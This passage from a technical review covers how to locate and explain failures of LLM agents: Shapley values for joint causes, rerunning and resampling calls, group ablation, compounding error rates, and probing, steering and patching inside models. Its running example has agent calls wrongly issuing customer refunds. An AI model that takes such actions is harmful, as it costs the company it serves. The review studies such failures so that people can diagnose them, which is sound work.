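In one case, either of two faulty calls is enough to cause a wrong refund. Call 8 wrongly writes "refund approved" in the case notes. Call 15 independently decides on a refund after reading memories of highly rated refunds. The final call issues a refund if it finds either the note or the decision, so correcting only one of the two calls doesn't stop it. A test that corrects one call at a time therefore shows no effect from either, although together they caused the whole failure.

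In the other case, the failure happens only if both calls go wrong. Call 8 proposes the refund, and call 15 checks it against company policy and wrongly approves it. Correcting either call prevents the refund, so both appear fully decisive.

Shapley values offer a way to divide the responsibility. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's gain among its members by averaging what each one adds over every order in which the members could join. Here the members are the faults. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the episode fails when only the faults in $S$ remain, and 0 if it succeeds. For two calls $A$ and $B$, the value for $A$ is

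$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{A\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\})\big]$$

If either fault alone is enough to cause the failure, $A$ causes it when it comes first and adds nothing when it comes second, so $\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. If the failure needs both faults, $A$ adds nothing when it comes first and causes the failure when it comes second, so $\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(0-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. By symmetry, $\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}$ in both cases.

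| | Each fault is enough | The failure needs both faults |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call 8 only | Refund | No refund |
| Correct call 15 only | Refund | No refund |
| Correct both calls | No refund | No refund |
| Effect of correcting one call | 0 for each | 1 for each |
| Shapley value | ½ for each | ½ for each |
| Du and Chen's degree of responsibility | ½ for each | 1 for each |

The Shapley values correctly show that the two calls share responsibility, which the one-call tests do not. But the values are the same in both columns, so the company can't use them to determine whether fixing one call would be enough. It can use Du and Chen's measure, which is one divided by the size of the smallest set of changes that includes the call and prevents the failure, counting only sets in which every change is necessary. (Their full formula also counts any other events the test has to hold fixed.)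 The first three rows show the same information more directly, so an investigator with two candidates should report those results alongside any score.

The definition of a single decisive error handles neither case well. When the failure needs both faults, the earliest-step rule selects call 8 and leaves out the check. When each fault is enough, no call qualifies on the strict reading. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to failures that no single correction repairs, by selecting the step whose correction reduces the failure most. In the refund example, neither correction alone reduces the failure, so the two calls tie. The extension helps only if the investigators can measure partial improvement.

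### Rerunning the episode

An investigator can check a candidate call by changing it and rerunning the rest of the episode. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a version of this idea, counterfactual checks, to distinguish errors whose correction would make the episode succeed from errors that only passed along an earlier one.

Ma and colleagues tested their candidates by editing and rerunning. They divided each failed episode into its separate attempts, had a judge propose one error per attempt, and rewrote the coordinating agent's plan or instructions at that point. They then ran each edited episode three times. Across three sets of questions, they tested 234 edits:

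- 49 edits led to success in at least two of the three runs.
- 16 brought the agents clearly closer to the answer.
- 46 made little difference although the agents followed them, which counts against the proposed cause.
- 123 were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the edit. One edit told the web agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent could only scroll one screen at a time.

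More than half the tests were therefore inconclusive. A successful edit shows where someone could repair the episode, but not necessarily where it went wrong, because a good instruction at call 15 may get the agent around a mistake made at call 8. An agent may also succeed on a second try by luck, so investigators should compare edited reruns with unedited ones from the same point.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) resamples calls without telling the model what to do differently. It keeps the episode up to a chosen call, has the same model produce that call again from the same input, and lets the agent continue to the end. Repeating this many times gives a failure rate for each call.

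Resampling one call also resamples everything after it. Suppose a run failed because of a bad choice at call 8, a choice the model makes 30% of the time in that situation. Resampling call 3, which was harmless, sends the agent through call 8 again, so 70% of the reruns succeed and call 3 looks as important as call 8. Reruns from call 9 all fail, because the bad choice is already in the history. Shah therefore selects the latest call with a statistically clear effect, which here is call 8.

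When two calls are faulty, Shah's rule can select a different call depending on whether the failure needs both faults or only one. Suppose calls 8 and 15 each go wrong 30% of the time, independently. If the failure needs both faults, resampling call 15 prevents it in 70% of reruns, so Shah's rule selects call 15, whereas the earliest-step rule selects call 8. If either fault is enough, resampling call 15 never helps, because the note from call 8 remains. Resampling call 8 also reruns call 15, which prevents the failure in the 49% of reruns where both go right. Shah's rule then selects call 8 and not call 15, although call 15's fault was enough to cause the failure.

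Resampling can also miss a cause if the model nearly always makes the same choice. If the memories of highly rated refunds lead to a refund 98% of the time, resampling that call changes almost nothing. The investigator would have to remove the memories or replace the action, and Shah's system supports both.

To handle joint causes, Shah estimates Shapley values from reruns. Each rerun keeps some calls as recorded and resamples the others. In a test on an artificial model of an agent, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The published total implies that each did so 30% of the time. The failure rate is then 0.09 if both steps are resampled, 0.3 if one is kept as recorded and 1 if both are. Each step's exact Shapley value is

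$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 - 0.09) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.3) = 0.455$$

Shah estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for a step that had no influence. The method therefore works where the answer is known, but Shah did not validate it on labeled failures of real agents.

It also takes a lot of compute. An episode of 40 calls has about a trillion possible combinations of kept and resampled calls, so Shah samples random orders instead. With 100 orders and 20 reruns per combination, and assuming every rerun also lasts 40 calls, one episode would need about 1.6 million new model calls, four times as many as in all the logs of the company in the running example. Resampling each call separately, with 20 reruns each, would take about 16,400.

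If earlier steps change, a recorded action may no longer fit them, as in an edited log. The reruns also need simulated tools, because an investigator can't issue real refunds thousands of times.

Joint causes are practical to test when the list of candidate calls is short. The company could have several judge models propose candidates and keep the three calls proposed most often. In and colleagues found that combining models from different developers gave better rankings than querying one model repeatedly. Three calls have eight combinations of corrected and uncorrected versions, so running each combination 20 times would take 160 reruns. These reruns would reveal both kinds of joint cause among the three calls, but not a cause that no judge proposed.

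### How many failures lead to the right call

In the running example, the flags caught 340 of the 1,000 failing episodes. Suppose a judge then finds the right call in 39% of those, the best result on long episodes in Who&When. If that rate is the same for flagged and unflagged episodes, the two steps together find the right call in $0.34 \times 0.39 \approx 0.13$ of all failures, or about 130. Of the 20 calls that the investigators select for circuit analysis, about 16 come from episodes that failed, and about six of those would be the right call.

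Based on the judge's confidence interval alone, the 13% could be anywhere from 8% to 20%. The two rates may not be independent, because a failure that is easy to flag is probably also easier to locate. The rate of locating failures among flagged episodes could therefore be higher than 39%.

An average can also hide large differences between kinds of failure. If the judge finds the right call in 45% of the 270 flagged failures with a conspicuous cause and 15% of the 70 with an inconspicuous one, its success rate across all flagged failures is about 39%. But among all failures, flagged or not, it finds the right call for about 122 of the 300 with a conspicuous cause and only 10 or 11 of the 700 with an inconspicuous one.

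## Checking for small effects spread over many calls

Looking for the call responsible for an effect makes sense only if a single call is responsible. An effect can also be spread over many calls, changing each one too slightly to stand out. A judge model asked to name the responsible call will usually name one anyway.

Small effects can be spread out in two ways. Many passages in an episode's history can each push the model slightly towards the same action, which an investigator can measure within that episode. A change such as a new system prompt can also make every call slightly more likely to go wrong, which an investigator can detect only by counting failures over many episodes.

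### Many small pushes towards one action

The gains $g_i$ that Qian and colleagues calculate divide up the total rise in the log-probability of the action, which is $\psi_n - \psi_1$ for $n$ pieces of history. An investigator can therefore calculate how much of that total the largest gains hold. If $g_{(1)}$ is the largest gain, $g_{(2)}$ the next largest and so on, the share of the top $k$ pieces is

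$$S_k = \frac{g_{(1)} + \dots + g_{(k)}}{\psi_n - \psi_1}$$

In the earlier refund example, the retrieved memory had a gain of 6.6 nats out of a total of 8.5, so its share was 78%. A nat is the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural, so a gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

Some pieces may make the action less likely. Their negative gains shrink the total, so the top share can exceed 100%. In that case, it is better to divide by the sum of the positive gains and report the negative gains separately.

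Now take an invented case with a much lower top share. A customer's file contains thirty short notes from earlier contacts, and each adds 0.2 nats to the log-probability of a refund. A memory of a highly rated refund adds 2 nats. Together they add 8 nats, which raises the probability of a refund from about 1 in 3,300 to 0.90. If the investigator removes the memory, the probability falls to

$$0.90 \times e^{-2} \approx 0.12$$

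Deleting the memory would prevent most refunds in this situation, but the memory accounts for only a quarter of the total gain, and the notes account for the rest. If the company deletes the memory and its staff then add ten more notes of the same kind, the probability of a refund returns to 0.90.

A method that keeps only the highest-scoring piece would select the memory for closer study and leave out all thirty notes. The investigator can calculate the top share from the gains they already have.

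### Removing pieces as a group

The calculation above assumes that each piece adds the same amount regardless of which other pieces are present. If the thirty notes instead all make the same point, the first one gets the full 6 nats and the other 29 get zero, because each note's gain depends on the order in which the notes are added. The top share is then 75%, so one note appears to be the cause, even though removing it changes nothing because the other 29 make the same point.

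The reverse can happen too. If several pieces have an effect only in combination, the last one to arrive receives the whole gain.

The remedy is group ablation, which removes several pieces together and measures how far the probability of the action falls. The table compares notes whose effects add up with notes that repeat each other.

| Pieces removed | Probability of a refund if the notes add up | Probability of a refund if the notes repeat each other |
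|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| First note | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Memory | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| First ten notes | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| All thirty notes | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| *Largest share of the gains* | *25% (memory)* | *75% (first note)* |

Removing all thirty notes shows that together they matter more than the memory in both cases. Removing only ten shows whether their effects add up or the notes repeat each other. Shapley values, which average over all orders in which the notes could be added, would be 0.2 nats per note in both cases, so they can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

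With 31 pieces there are about two billion possible groups, so the investigator has to choose which to test. Natural groups are all pieces from one source (such as the memory store), all pieces that mention refunds, or everything that one earlier call wrote. The investigator could also remove a random half of the pieces, repeat this perhaps a hundred times, and fit a linear model to estimate each piece's effect. Qian and colleagues mention linear models as one possible way to score sentences.

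If a later thought by the agent repeats something from the notes, the investigator has to remove that thought too or rerun the agent from before it. Removing a lot of text may also change the model's behavior whatever the text is about, so for a fair comparison the investigator has to remove the same amount of unrelated text in a separate test.

### Evidence that agents drift gradually

The thirty notes are invented, but there is some evidence that real episodes go wrong gradually. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) used a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. In 515 model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so neither its ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the difference.

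For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. Lee then scored each run from 0 to 1 by dividing the number of tools it shared with this list by the number of distinct tools in the run and the list combined. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher than failed runs of the same model on the same task, which corresponds to a modest rise of about 5 percentage points in the chance of success.

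The gap grew mostly late in the run, from close to zero at 10% of the way through to about 0.01 at 25% and 50%, 0.015 at 75% and 0.039 at the end. Only the last two values were statistically significant. Runs that left the usual set of tools early were no more likely to fail than runs that left it late. Lee concludes that a single early mistake does not separate failure from success in these cases.

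The measurements don't support a conclusion that strong. Runs that have called only a few tools have had little opportunity to differ, so the score is bound to be less sensitive early on. The score also records only tool names, so if an agent uses the right tool at call 3 but looks up the wrong customer, the score doesn't change until the mistake leads the agent to use different tools.

Lee also found that the calls depend on each other. After a call to a tool outside the usual set, the chance that the next call was also outside it rose by 22.7 percentage points. Part of this may be repetition, because agents retried the same failed tool in about 47% of error events. The link was also nearly as strong in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7 points). Still, if one stray call makes the next more likely, the first call's total effect is larger than its small direct effect, which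 makes it a better target for study than a call with such a small direct effect would normally be.

### A slightly higher error rate on every call

Suppose an agent makes 40 calls per episode, each call has the same probability $p$ of a serious error, the errors are independent, and one error is enough to ruin the episode. The probability of success is then

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-p)^{40}$$

A change that raises the error rate per call from 1% to 2% would reduce the share of episodes that succeed from 67% to 45%.

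Someone who opens the failed episodes will still find a faulty call in each. At the 2% rate, 66% of failed episodes contain exactly one faulty call, and correcting it would have saved the episode. That call meets the strict definition of a decisive call, and a good judge model might well find it. But half of all the faulty calls would have occurred at the old rate, and it is impossible to tell from a single call which half it belongs to. Circuit analysis of 20 such calls might find 20 different mistakes and miss the prompt change that made them all more likely.

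The shared cause is visible in the error rate, so the investigator has to compare two conditions, such as the old prompt and the new one, on the same mix of tasks. This works like group ablation applied to every call at once. The usual formula gives the number of calls needed in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.98\,]}{(0.02 - 0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

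That is only 58 episodes per condition, but it assumes that every call is correctly labeled as faulty or sound. Suppose a judge model flags 80% of faulty calls and 5% of sound ones. The apparent error rates are then 5.75% and 6.5%, and the number of calls needed per condition rises to about 16,000. A 5% false alarm rate is optimistic for current judges.

Errors also tend to cluster within episodes, because some episodes are harder than others. Even a correlation of 0.05 between calls in the same episode would roughly triple the number of calls needed, from 2,300 to 6,800.

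Counting failed episodes takes less work. Detecting a fall in success from 67% to 45% takes about 75 episodes per condition, and no calls have to be labeled. The comparison shows that the new prompt does harm, but not how it does so. It also requires an outcome measure that detects the relevant failures, and an ordinary outcome check would miss unrequested refunds.

### Whether errors really compound independently

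Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured how success declines with the number of steps, using nine models, four artificial tasks with exact answers, and 10,664 runs. In three of the tasks, the model carried out a series of operations to update account balances, edit a short string, or keep track of a variable. In the fourth, it followed a hidden chain, using a tool to inspect one link at a time. For 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a curve with a constant success rate per step, which independent errors would produce, fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop.

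The results on the hidden chain don't fit a constant success rate per step well. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of eight-step runs. At a constant rate, it would have succeeded in $0.87^2$, or 76%, of 16-step runs, but it succeeded in 13%. Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 also declined faster than a constant rate implies. The published percentages are all consistent with 15 runs per model and length, so each is imprecise, but the three large models show the same pattern.

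In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising risk of error. The drop could also result from a constant risk if mistakes persist, as when a wrong account balance makes every later balance wrong. Mittal did find that agents seldom recovered from their first error, which typically came about a third of the way through. An investigator could tell the two explanations apart by measuring, at each step, what share of the runs still correct up to then make their first error.

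If mistakes persist, the first faulty call is a reasonable place to start. That favors triage, but the call may be hard to find in a log. According to Mittal, the intermediate steps of a failing run look normal in isolation, so a monitor that checks only final results reacts too late. This is an inference, and the paper doesn't test whether a judge model reading each step would notice the error.

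Mittal also projects the results onto longer tasks. The paper gives a mean success rate per step of 0.61 and projects 42% success over eight steps and 24% over a hundred. These projections don't follow from a single rate of 0.61, which would give about 2% over eight steps ($0.61^8$). They might be averages over many models and tasks, where the easy combinations keep succeeding however long the run is and hold the average up. A company that pools easy and hard episodes should expect the same problem when it tries to infer one error rate per call.

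In another comparison, Mittal put all the operations into a single call. The success rate then started lower but declined about as fast with each added operation. Small errors can therefore accumulate within a call as well as between calls. Shortening the model's history made the decline steeper, which is another reason to include the control removal in a group ablation. None of the nine models is among today's strongest, so the error rates themselves are out of date.

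*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". One of its counterexamples is a benchmark in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed and rarely recovered. The collapses were not clearly related to how full the model's context window was. If many small independent errors were responsible, most runs would end up somewhere between profit and collapse.

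The kinds of error can also change as tasks get longer. For *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs in four domains and found that planning and memory failures became dominant as length increased. An error rate measured on short tasks may therefore miss much of what goes wrong on long ones.

### When one wrong step starts the failure

The strongest case for triage comes from tasks in which an agent makes progress, then makes one mistake and never recovers. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 327 retail tasks in an environment with 1,665 tools. The agent can't see all the tools at once, so it has to search for them, and it needs the output of some tools as input for others. Episodes average about 25 turns. Of the ten models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, solving 77.1% of tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9%.

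Liu and colleagues counted a call as progress if it produced a new value that at least one valid route to the answer needed. They then sorted the failed episodes of four models. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures and 71.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, the agent made some progress, then made a call that did not help, and never made progress again. Across all four models, the agent got back on course in only 3.0% of failures.

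An investigator could probably learn something by studying the first unhelpful call in such an episode. In 78.0% of the unhelpful calls in failed episodes, the agent had already found a tool that would have advanced the task but chose something else. That choice is a well-defined event to study inside the model.

However, the sorting doesn't prove that the first unhelpful call caused the failure. Any episode that makes progress and later stalls has a first unhelpful call, even if the model didn't know how to continue and would have gone wrong at the next call instead. Liu and colleagues didn't test this by correcting that call and rerunning the episode. Useful tools came up again after the unhelpful call in 42.5% of cases, but the agents still didn't reliably recover, which suggests a continuing problem as well as a single mistake.

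In 74.1% of the unhelpful calls, the agent used a tool from its most recent searches, but in 44.7% of the cases where a useful tool was available, that tool came from an older search. If the model favors recent search results throughout, this one bias causes many separate errors. Triage can then find the right call in each episode and still miss their shared cause.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) also found early mistakes in coding agents. In *Failure as a Process*, they examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models. An AI model drafted the labels, and two people checked every run. The median run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7 and the first visible sign of trouble at around step 16, so an investigator who starts from the visible sign would have to work back about nine steps.

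Independent errors would also produce a first error roughly this early. In this study, 34% of all runs succeeded. If each step in a 27-step run had the same risk of a fatal error, that success rate would put the median first error in the failed runs at about step 10. The study's figure, step 7, is only slightly earlier, and a failed run may be long only because the agent kept trying after its mistake. The annotators had to name one decisive error in every failed run, so we can't tell from the labels how many of those runs had no such error.

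Zhao and colleagues found that the agent made at least one error and recovered in 71% of the successful runs, which contradicts the assumption that one error is enough to ruin an episode. Agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, but they did so before recovery became impossible in only 37% of failed runs. A change that makes agents slightly worse at noticing errors could therefore lower the success rate without adding any errors. An investigator who counts only faulty calls would miss this change.

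### Signs that a cause is spread out

The top share, the effect of correcting one call, and the position of the blamed calls each help to distinguish a small effect spread over many calls from a local cause, but none is enough on its own.

| | Many small pushes in one episode | Slightly higher error rate on every call | One local cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest gain | Low, unless pieces repeat each other | Can be high in each episode | High |
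| Correcting one call | Seldom restores success | Often restores success while errors are rare | Usually restores success |
| Position of the blamed calls | Scattered | Spread over the episode, somewhat more often early | Concentrated on one kind of call |

The clearest sign of many small effects is that even the largest one makes up only a small share of the total. If 40 calls each add 0.15 nats to the log probability of the bad action, and its final probability is 0.90, correcting one call lowers that probability only to 0.77. Investigators would still see the failure in most reruns and might conclude that they had picked the wrong call, even though correcting any other single call would have helped no more.

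Correcting single calls is a weak test for a raised error rate. If an episode has 40 independent calls, each with a 2% chance of error, correcting the first faulty call and rerunning the rest saves 66% of failed episodes. That share falls to 31% at a 5% error rate and 7% at a 10% error rate. In the running example, 10% of episodes fail, which would correspond to an error in about one call in 380. Correcting the first faulty call would then save 95% of the failed episodes, even if a single flaw in the prompt caused all the errors. A high rate of successful corrections therefore confirms that the investigators found the right calls, but it doesn't rule out a shared cause.

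Failed corrections can also have other explanations. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The model labelled only 35 as runs where restoring the agent's state to just before the first fault would have been enough. In 56, according to its labels, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it. An investigator could locate such faults, and they can explain a failed correction without a small effect spread over many calls. Nobody reran the episodes to test the labels.

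The positions of the blamed calls are informative only when compared with the pattern that a constant error rate would produce. That pattern is even if investigators mark every faulty call, but weighted toward early calls if they mark only the first in each episode. With 40 calls and a 2% error rate per call, marking only the first would give the four quarters of the episode 33%, 27%, 22% and 18% of the blame. A much larger share in one quarter suggests a local cause, or a judge model that tends to select calls from that part of any log. Running the same judge on episodes without errors, with the instruction to name the most doubtful call, would show whether it has this tendency.

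## Opening the chosen call: causes spread across components or set earlier

Even if triage correctly identifies the call in which the agent went wrong, investigators still have to find the cause inside the model. The web-agent experiment by Aghzal and colleagues is a good test of the standard tools on a realistic failure. The researchers could often predict the error before the model had written anything, and they could prevent it in most cases, but they couldn't identify the mechanism behind it.

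### A web agent that names missing page elements

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and worked on live websites. At each step, its prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of the actions available on the page. The model had to write a one-sentence thought and then pick an action from the list. Any action that wasn't on the list counted as a hallucination. The agent took 2,071 actions over 300 episodes, and 32.6% of them were hallucinations.

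In one episode, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer. It tried to type into a box labeled "Search make, model, or keyword", which the list didn't contain. It could have started by clicking the "Shop" link instead. In many of the errors, the agent similarly followed a sensible strategy that the page didn't support. The researchers also translated the activations of the later layers into words. In hallucinated cases, these words tended to be general labels such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", and at layer 24 often the Chinese word for "search". The model seems to have settled on searching without connecting it to anything on the page.

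### Predicting the error before the model writes

Aghzal and colleagues trained probes at three positions: the end of the prompt, the start of the selector (the part of an action that identifies the page element), and the start of the element's name inside the selector. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written even its thought, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.80 on 356 test actions from unseen episodes. This means the probe scores a random hallucinated action higher than a random valid one 80% of the time. If the scores in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of hallucinations also flags about 36% of valid actions.

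The researchers conclude that the model has already committed to a hallucinated action before it starts to write. The result fits that conclusion, but a probe could also score well by detecting a risky situation, such as a page without a search box. The prompt also includes a verdict on each earlier step it lists, so the probe may partly detect that the agent has just failed on the same page. Resampling could help separate these explanations. Nearly all reruns from the same prompt should name a missing element if the model has already committed, but only some should if the situation is merely risky. Aghzal and colleagues don't report such reruns.

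Under either explanation, an investigator who studies only the words that name the missing element starts too late.

### Steering the model away from the error

To test whether the information that the probe read affects the output, the researchers used steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the activations while the model runs. They took the direction from the probe. If $w$ is the list of the probe's weights and $\sigma$ is the spread of each activation in the training data, the direction is

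$$\hat{v} = -\frac{w/\sigma}{\lVert w/\sigma \rVert}$$

The minus sign makes the vector $\hat{v}$ point toward valid actions. The researchers added $\alpha\hat{v}$ at one position and tried five values of the strength $\alpha$. The table shows some of the results. "Spoiled" means a valid action turned into a hallucination.

| Position and layer | Strength | Hallucinations corrected | Valid actions spoiled |
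|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt, layer 18 | 40 | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Start of selector, layer 17 | 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% |
| Start of selector, layer 17 | 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Start of selector, layer 17 | 80 | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Start of element's name, layer 18 | 20 | 46.3% | 10.1% |

At the best setting, steering every action would reduce the hallucination rate from 32.6% to about 9.5%. However, an action counts as "corrected" if its replacement is on the list, even if the replacement is useless for the task. The researchers don't report whether steered agents finished more tasks. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 41 hallucinated actions, which would give the 85.4% correction rate a 95% confidence interval of about 72–93%. That rate is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best result from 30 combinations of position, layer and strength.

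The probe reached its AUC of 0.80 at the end of the prompt, but steering there corrected at most 41.5% of hallucinations. The 85% correction rate came from steering at the start of the selector, after the model had written its thought and chosen a type of action, such as clicking or typing. The early signal therefore has some influence, but much of what determines the error seems easier to change later.

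The direction also depended on the prompt's format. Aghzal and colleagues replaced the JSON list of actions with a numbered list and reran the same 300 tasks. The probes became much less accurate, and the original steering direction corrected 58.1% of hallucinations instead of 85.4%. The researchers infer that the direction mixes the tendency to hallucinate with details of the format.

The order of the answer might also explain the weaker steering. In the new format, the model had to write the element's visible text before the selector, while in the old one it wrote the selector first. By the time the researchers steered the model, it might already have written "Search" and simply continued from there. Changing the list without changing the order of the answer would separate the two explanations. Either way, a company has to test a probe or steering direction again after any change to its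 harness.

### Looking for the responsible components

Successful steering does not show which parts of the model produce the relevant activations. Aghzal and colleagues first disturbed one component at a time in valid cases, at the start of the element's name, by multiplying the output of each feed-forward block by ten and adding random noise to each attention head. Disturbing most components had little effect. Some disturbances made the model name a missing element, but the names were often meaningless strings of characters rather than something plausible like a search box, so the tests did not reproduce the failure the researchers wanted to explain.

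They then changed components in groups, because earlier work had reduced other kinds of hallucination by strengthening attention heads and weakening feed-forward blocks. The best of several dozen combinations tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of the feed-forward blocks in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of hallucinations but spoiled 2.4% of valid actions, which would lower the overall hallucination rate only from 32.6% to 31.3%. Changing the ten heads that scored highest in the one-at-a-time tests corrected only about 4.5% of hallucinations. Most components in the best combination had shown little effect when changed alone, so an investigator who kept only the strongest ones would have missed it.

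The researchers conclude that the computation is spread over many components. The gap between 85.4% and 8.9% is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the two interventions were at different positions. At the start of the element's name, where the researchers changed the components, steering corrected at most 46.3%. Scaling also strengthens everything an attention head does, while the steering direction came from a probe trained to separate valid actions from hallucinations. A small circuit that responds only to a more specific change could still exist.

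A sparse autoencoder didn't reveal such a circuit either. The ten features that differed most between hallucinated and valid cases mostly promoted words unrelated to the error. The researchers suggest that an autoencoder trained on ordinary text may lack features for things that arise only when a model acts, such as keeping to a plan.

### Which part of the prompt matters

Aghzal and colleagues applied activation patching to cases where the model began the element's name with "Search". They corrupted one part of the prompt with noise and measured the probability of that word. It fell to 0.33 when they corrupted the list of actions, but stayed near 0.68 when they corrupted the task description or the start of the selector. They then restored the original activations piece by piece.

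After the list was corrupted, restoring the last layer's activations at the position that predicts the word produced the largest recovery, 0.36. The model computes the word directly from those activations, so restoring them brings back the original output whatever the cause was. The 0.36 therefore measures the list's total effect but does not show where in the model that effect occurs. Restoring the best single attention layer recovered 0.075, and restoring the best single feed-forward block recovered 0.067.

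Knowing that the list of actions matters also doesn't show what about it caused the choice. In the Eiffel Tower example, the researcher changes one name and the answer changes. A list of actions has many entries, and the cause could be one of them, a missing one, or something about the list as a whole. The relevant part of the prompt also varied between steps. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element earlier in the episode. Corrupting the list in those steps left the agent's choice unchanged, because the model could recover the name from the history. An investigator who tested only the list would wrongly conclude that it had no role in those steps.

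All of these results concern one model with seven billion parameters and one type of error. Aghzal and colleagues argue from other studies that agents that write code, call tools or control robots would present the same difficulties, but they didn't test any such agents.

### Why patching needs matched pairs

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, so what it can show depends on how the two prompts differ. If they differ in one word, every difference in the activations comes from that word. If the page, the task and the history all differ, the copied activations carry the effects of all three, and the investigator can't tell which one mattered. The prompts also have to line up, so that each position has the same role in both.

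Circuit analysis makes two assumptions, which Aghzal and colleagues call localizability and stationarity. Localizability means that a small set of positions and components within one step accounts for the behavior, and that roughly the same set does so from case to case. Stationarity means that the inputs remain comparable from one step to the next. Agents routinely violate stationarity because every action lengthens the history and can change the page. A failed step and a successful one usually differ in page, task and history.

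In their earlier position paper, Aghzal and colleagues add a third assumption, that everything relevant happens inside the model. A web agent may carry out the same computation before and after a website update but succeed in only one of the two runs. Comparing activations from those runs would not reveal the cause, because it is on the website.

The researchers tried to create matched pairs by removing the model's chosen valid action from the list and running the model again. It hallucinated in only 38% of cases. One step later, the model chose the same action in the original and edited runs just 28% of the time. The pages reached in the two runs had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means identical sets of words.

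This divergence is a serious problem for comparing whole episodes, but less so for triage, because an investigator who studies one call can run both versions of it and stop there. In the 38% of cases where the deletion led to a hallucination, the two prompts for that step differ by a single list entry. They are close to a matched pair, especially if the investigator replaces the deleted entry with an irrelevant one of the same length. Aghzal and colleagues don't report patching between these prompts. Such pairs would still leave some doubt, because a hallucination caused by a deleted entry may work differently from one that occurs naturally.

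### A decision that researchers could localize

Patching worked much better in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026), which studied the simpler choice between calling a tool and answering in text. The models tested begin every tool call with a special marker, so the decision shows in the first thing they write. Changing one verb in the request often reversed the decision. Qwen3-8B called the tool when asked to "save" a piece of code but answered in text when asked to "explore" the same code.

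The researchers built 500 pairs of prompts that differed only in this verb, keeping only pairs in which the decision changed. They then copied the activations at the last prompt position in layer 24 of 36 from the "save" runs into the "explore" runs. This made the model call the tool in all 200 test pairs. They also averaged the difference in activations between the two kinds of run over the other 300 pairs to get a single direction they could add or subtract.

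| Setting (Qwen3-8B) | Tool calls stopped by subtracting | Tool calls started by adding |
|---|---|---|
| Coding pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database and email tasks | 100% | 100% |
| Requests that only imply a need for a tool | 93.1% | not tested |
| Ongoing customer-service episodes | 36.7% | 70.0% |

The 100% from patching is less remarkable than it looks, because the researchers had selected pairs that showed the contrast, and activations this late in the model, at the position where it predicts the next word, contain most of what determines that word. The finding that one average direction works across many prompts and on new tools is stronger evidence, although the researchers adjusted the direction's strength for the web, database and email tasks.

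The customer-service episodes most resemble the cases triage has to handle. Their prompts were 5,000 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long and offered 16 to 43 tools. Across the seven models tested, subtracting the direction stopped between 36.7% and 97.0% of tool calls in these episodes, and adding it started between 7.5% and 92.0%. A random direction of the same strength changed at most 1.5% of decisions, so the effect is real, but at the low end of the range most tool calls remained after subtraction.

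Gong and colleagues also explained part of how the model decides whether to call a tool. The instructions on how to format a tool call create a strong tendency to make one, and verbs such as "discuss" activate features that suppress that tendency. When they switched off five of these features, the model called the tool in 25.5% of the prompts that it would otherwise have answered with text.

They did not find a small circuit that accounts for the whole decision, though. One search method picked out 18 components of Qwen3-8B, and copying their outputs restored the full effect, but random sets of the same size restored 98% of it. Another method ranked the connections between components. The top 2,000 connections included all 18 components but restored none of the effect. Restoring 81% took 100,000 connections among 1,075 components.

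So the two experiments differ less than their headline results suggest. In both, a direction changes the behavior and many components contribute to it. Gong and colleagues got further because the decision has two outcomes, appears in one token and depends on one word they could change. They also studied a decision rather than a failure, and their tests don't cover whether calling the tool was the right choice.

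### Comparing two answers to the same prompt

When investigators can't build a matched prompt, they can keep the prompt and compare two possible outputs. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, did this for failures on four standard benchmarks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and for an alternative that would have put the answer right. They then took the difference between the model's raw scores for the two:

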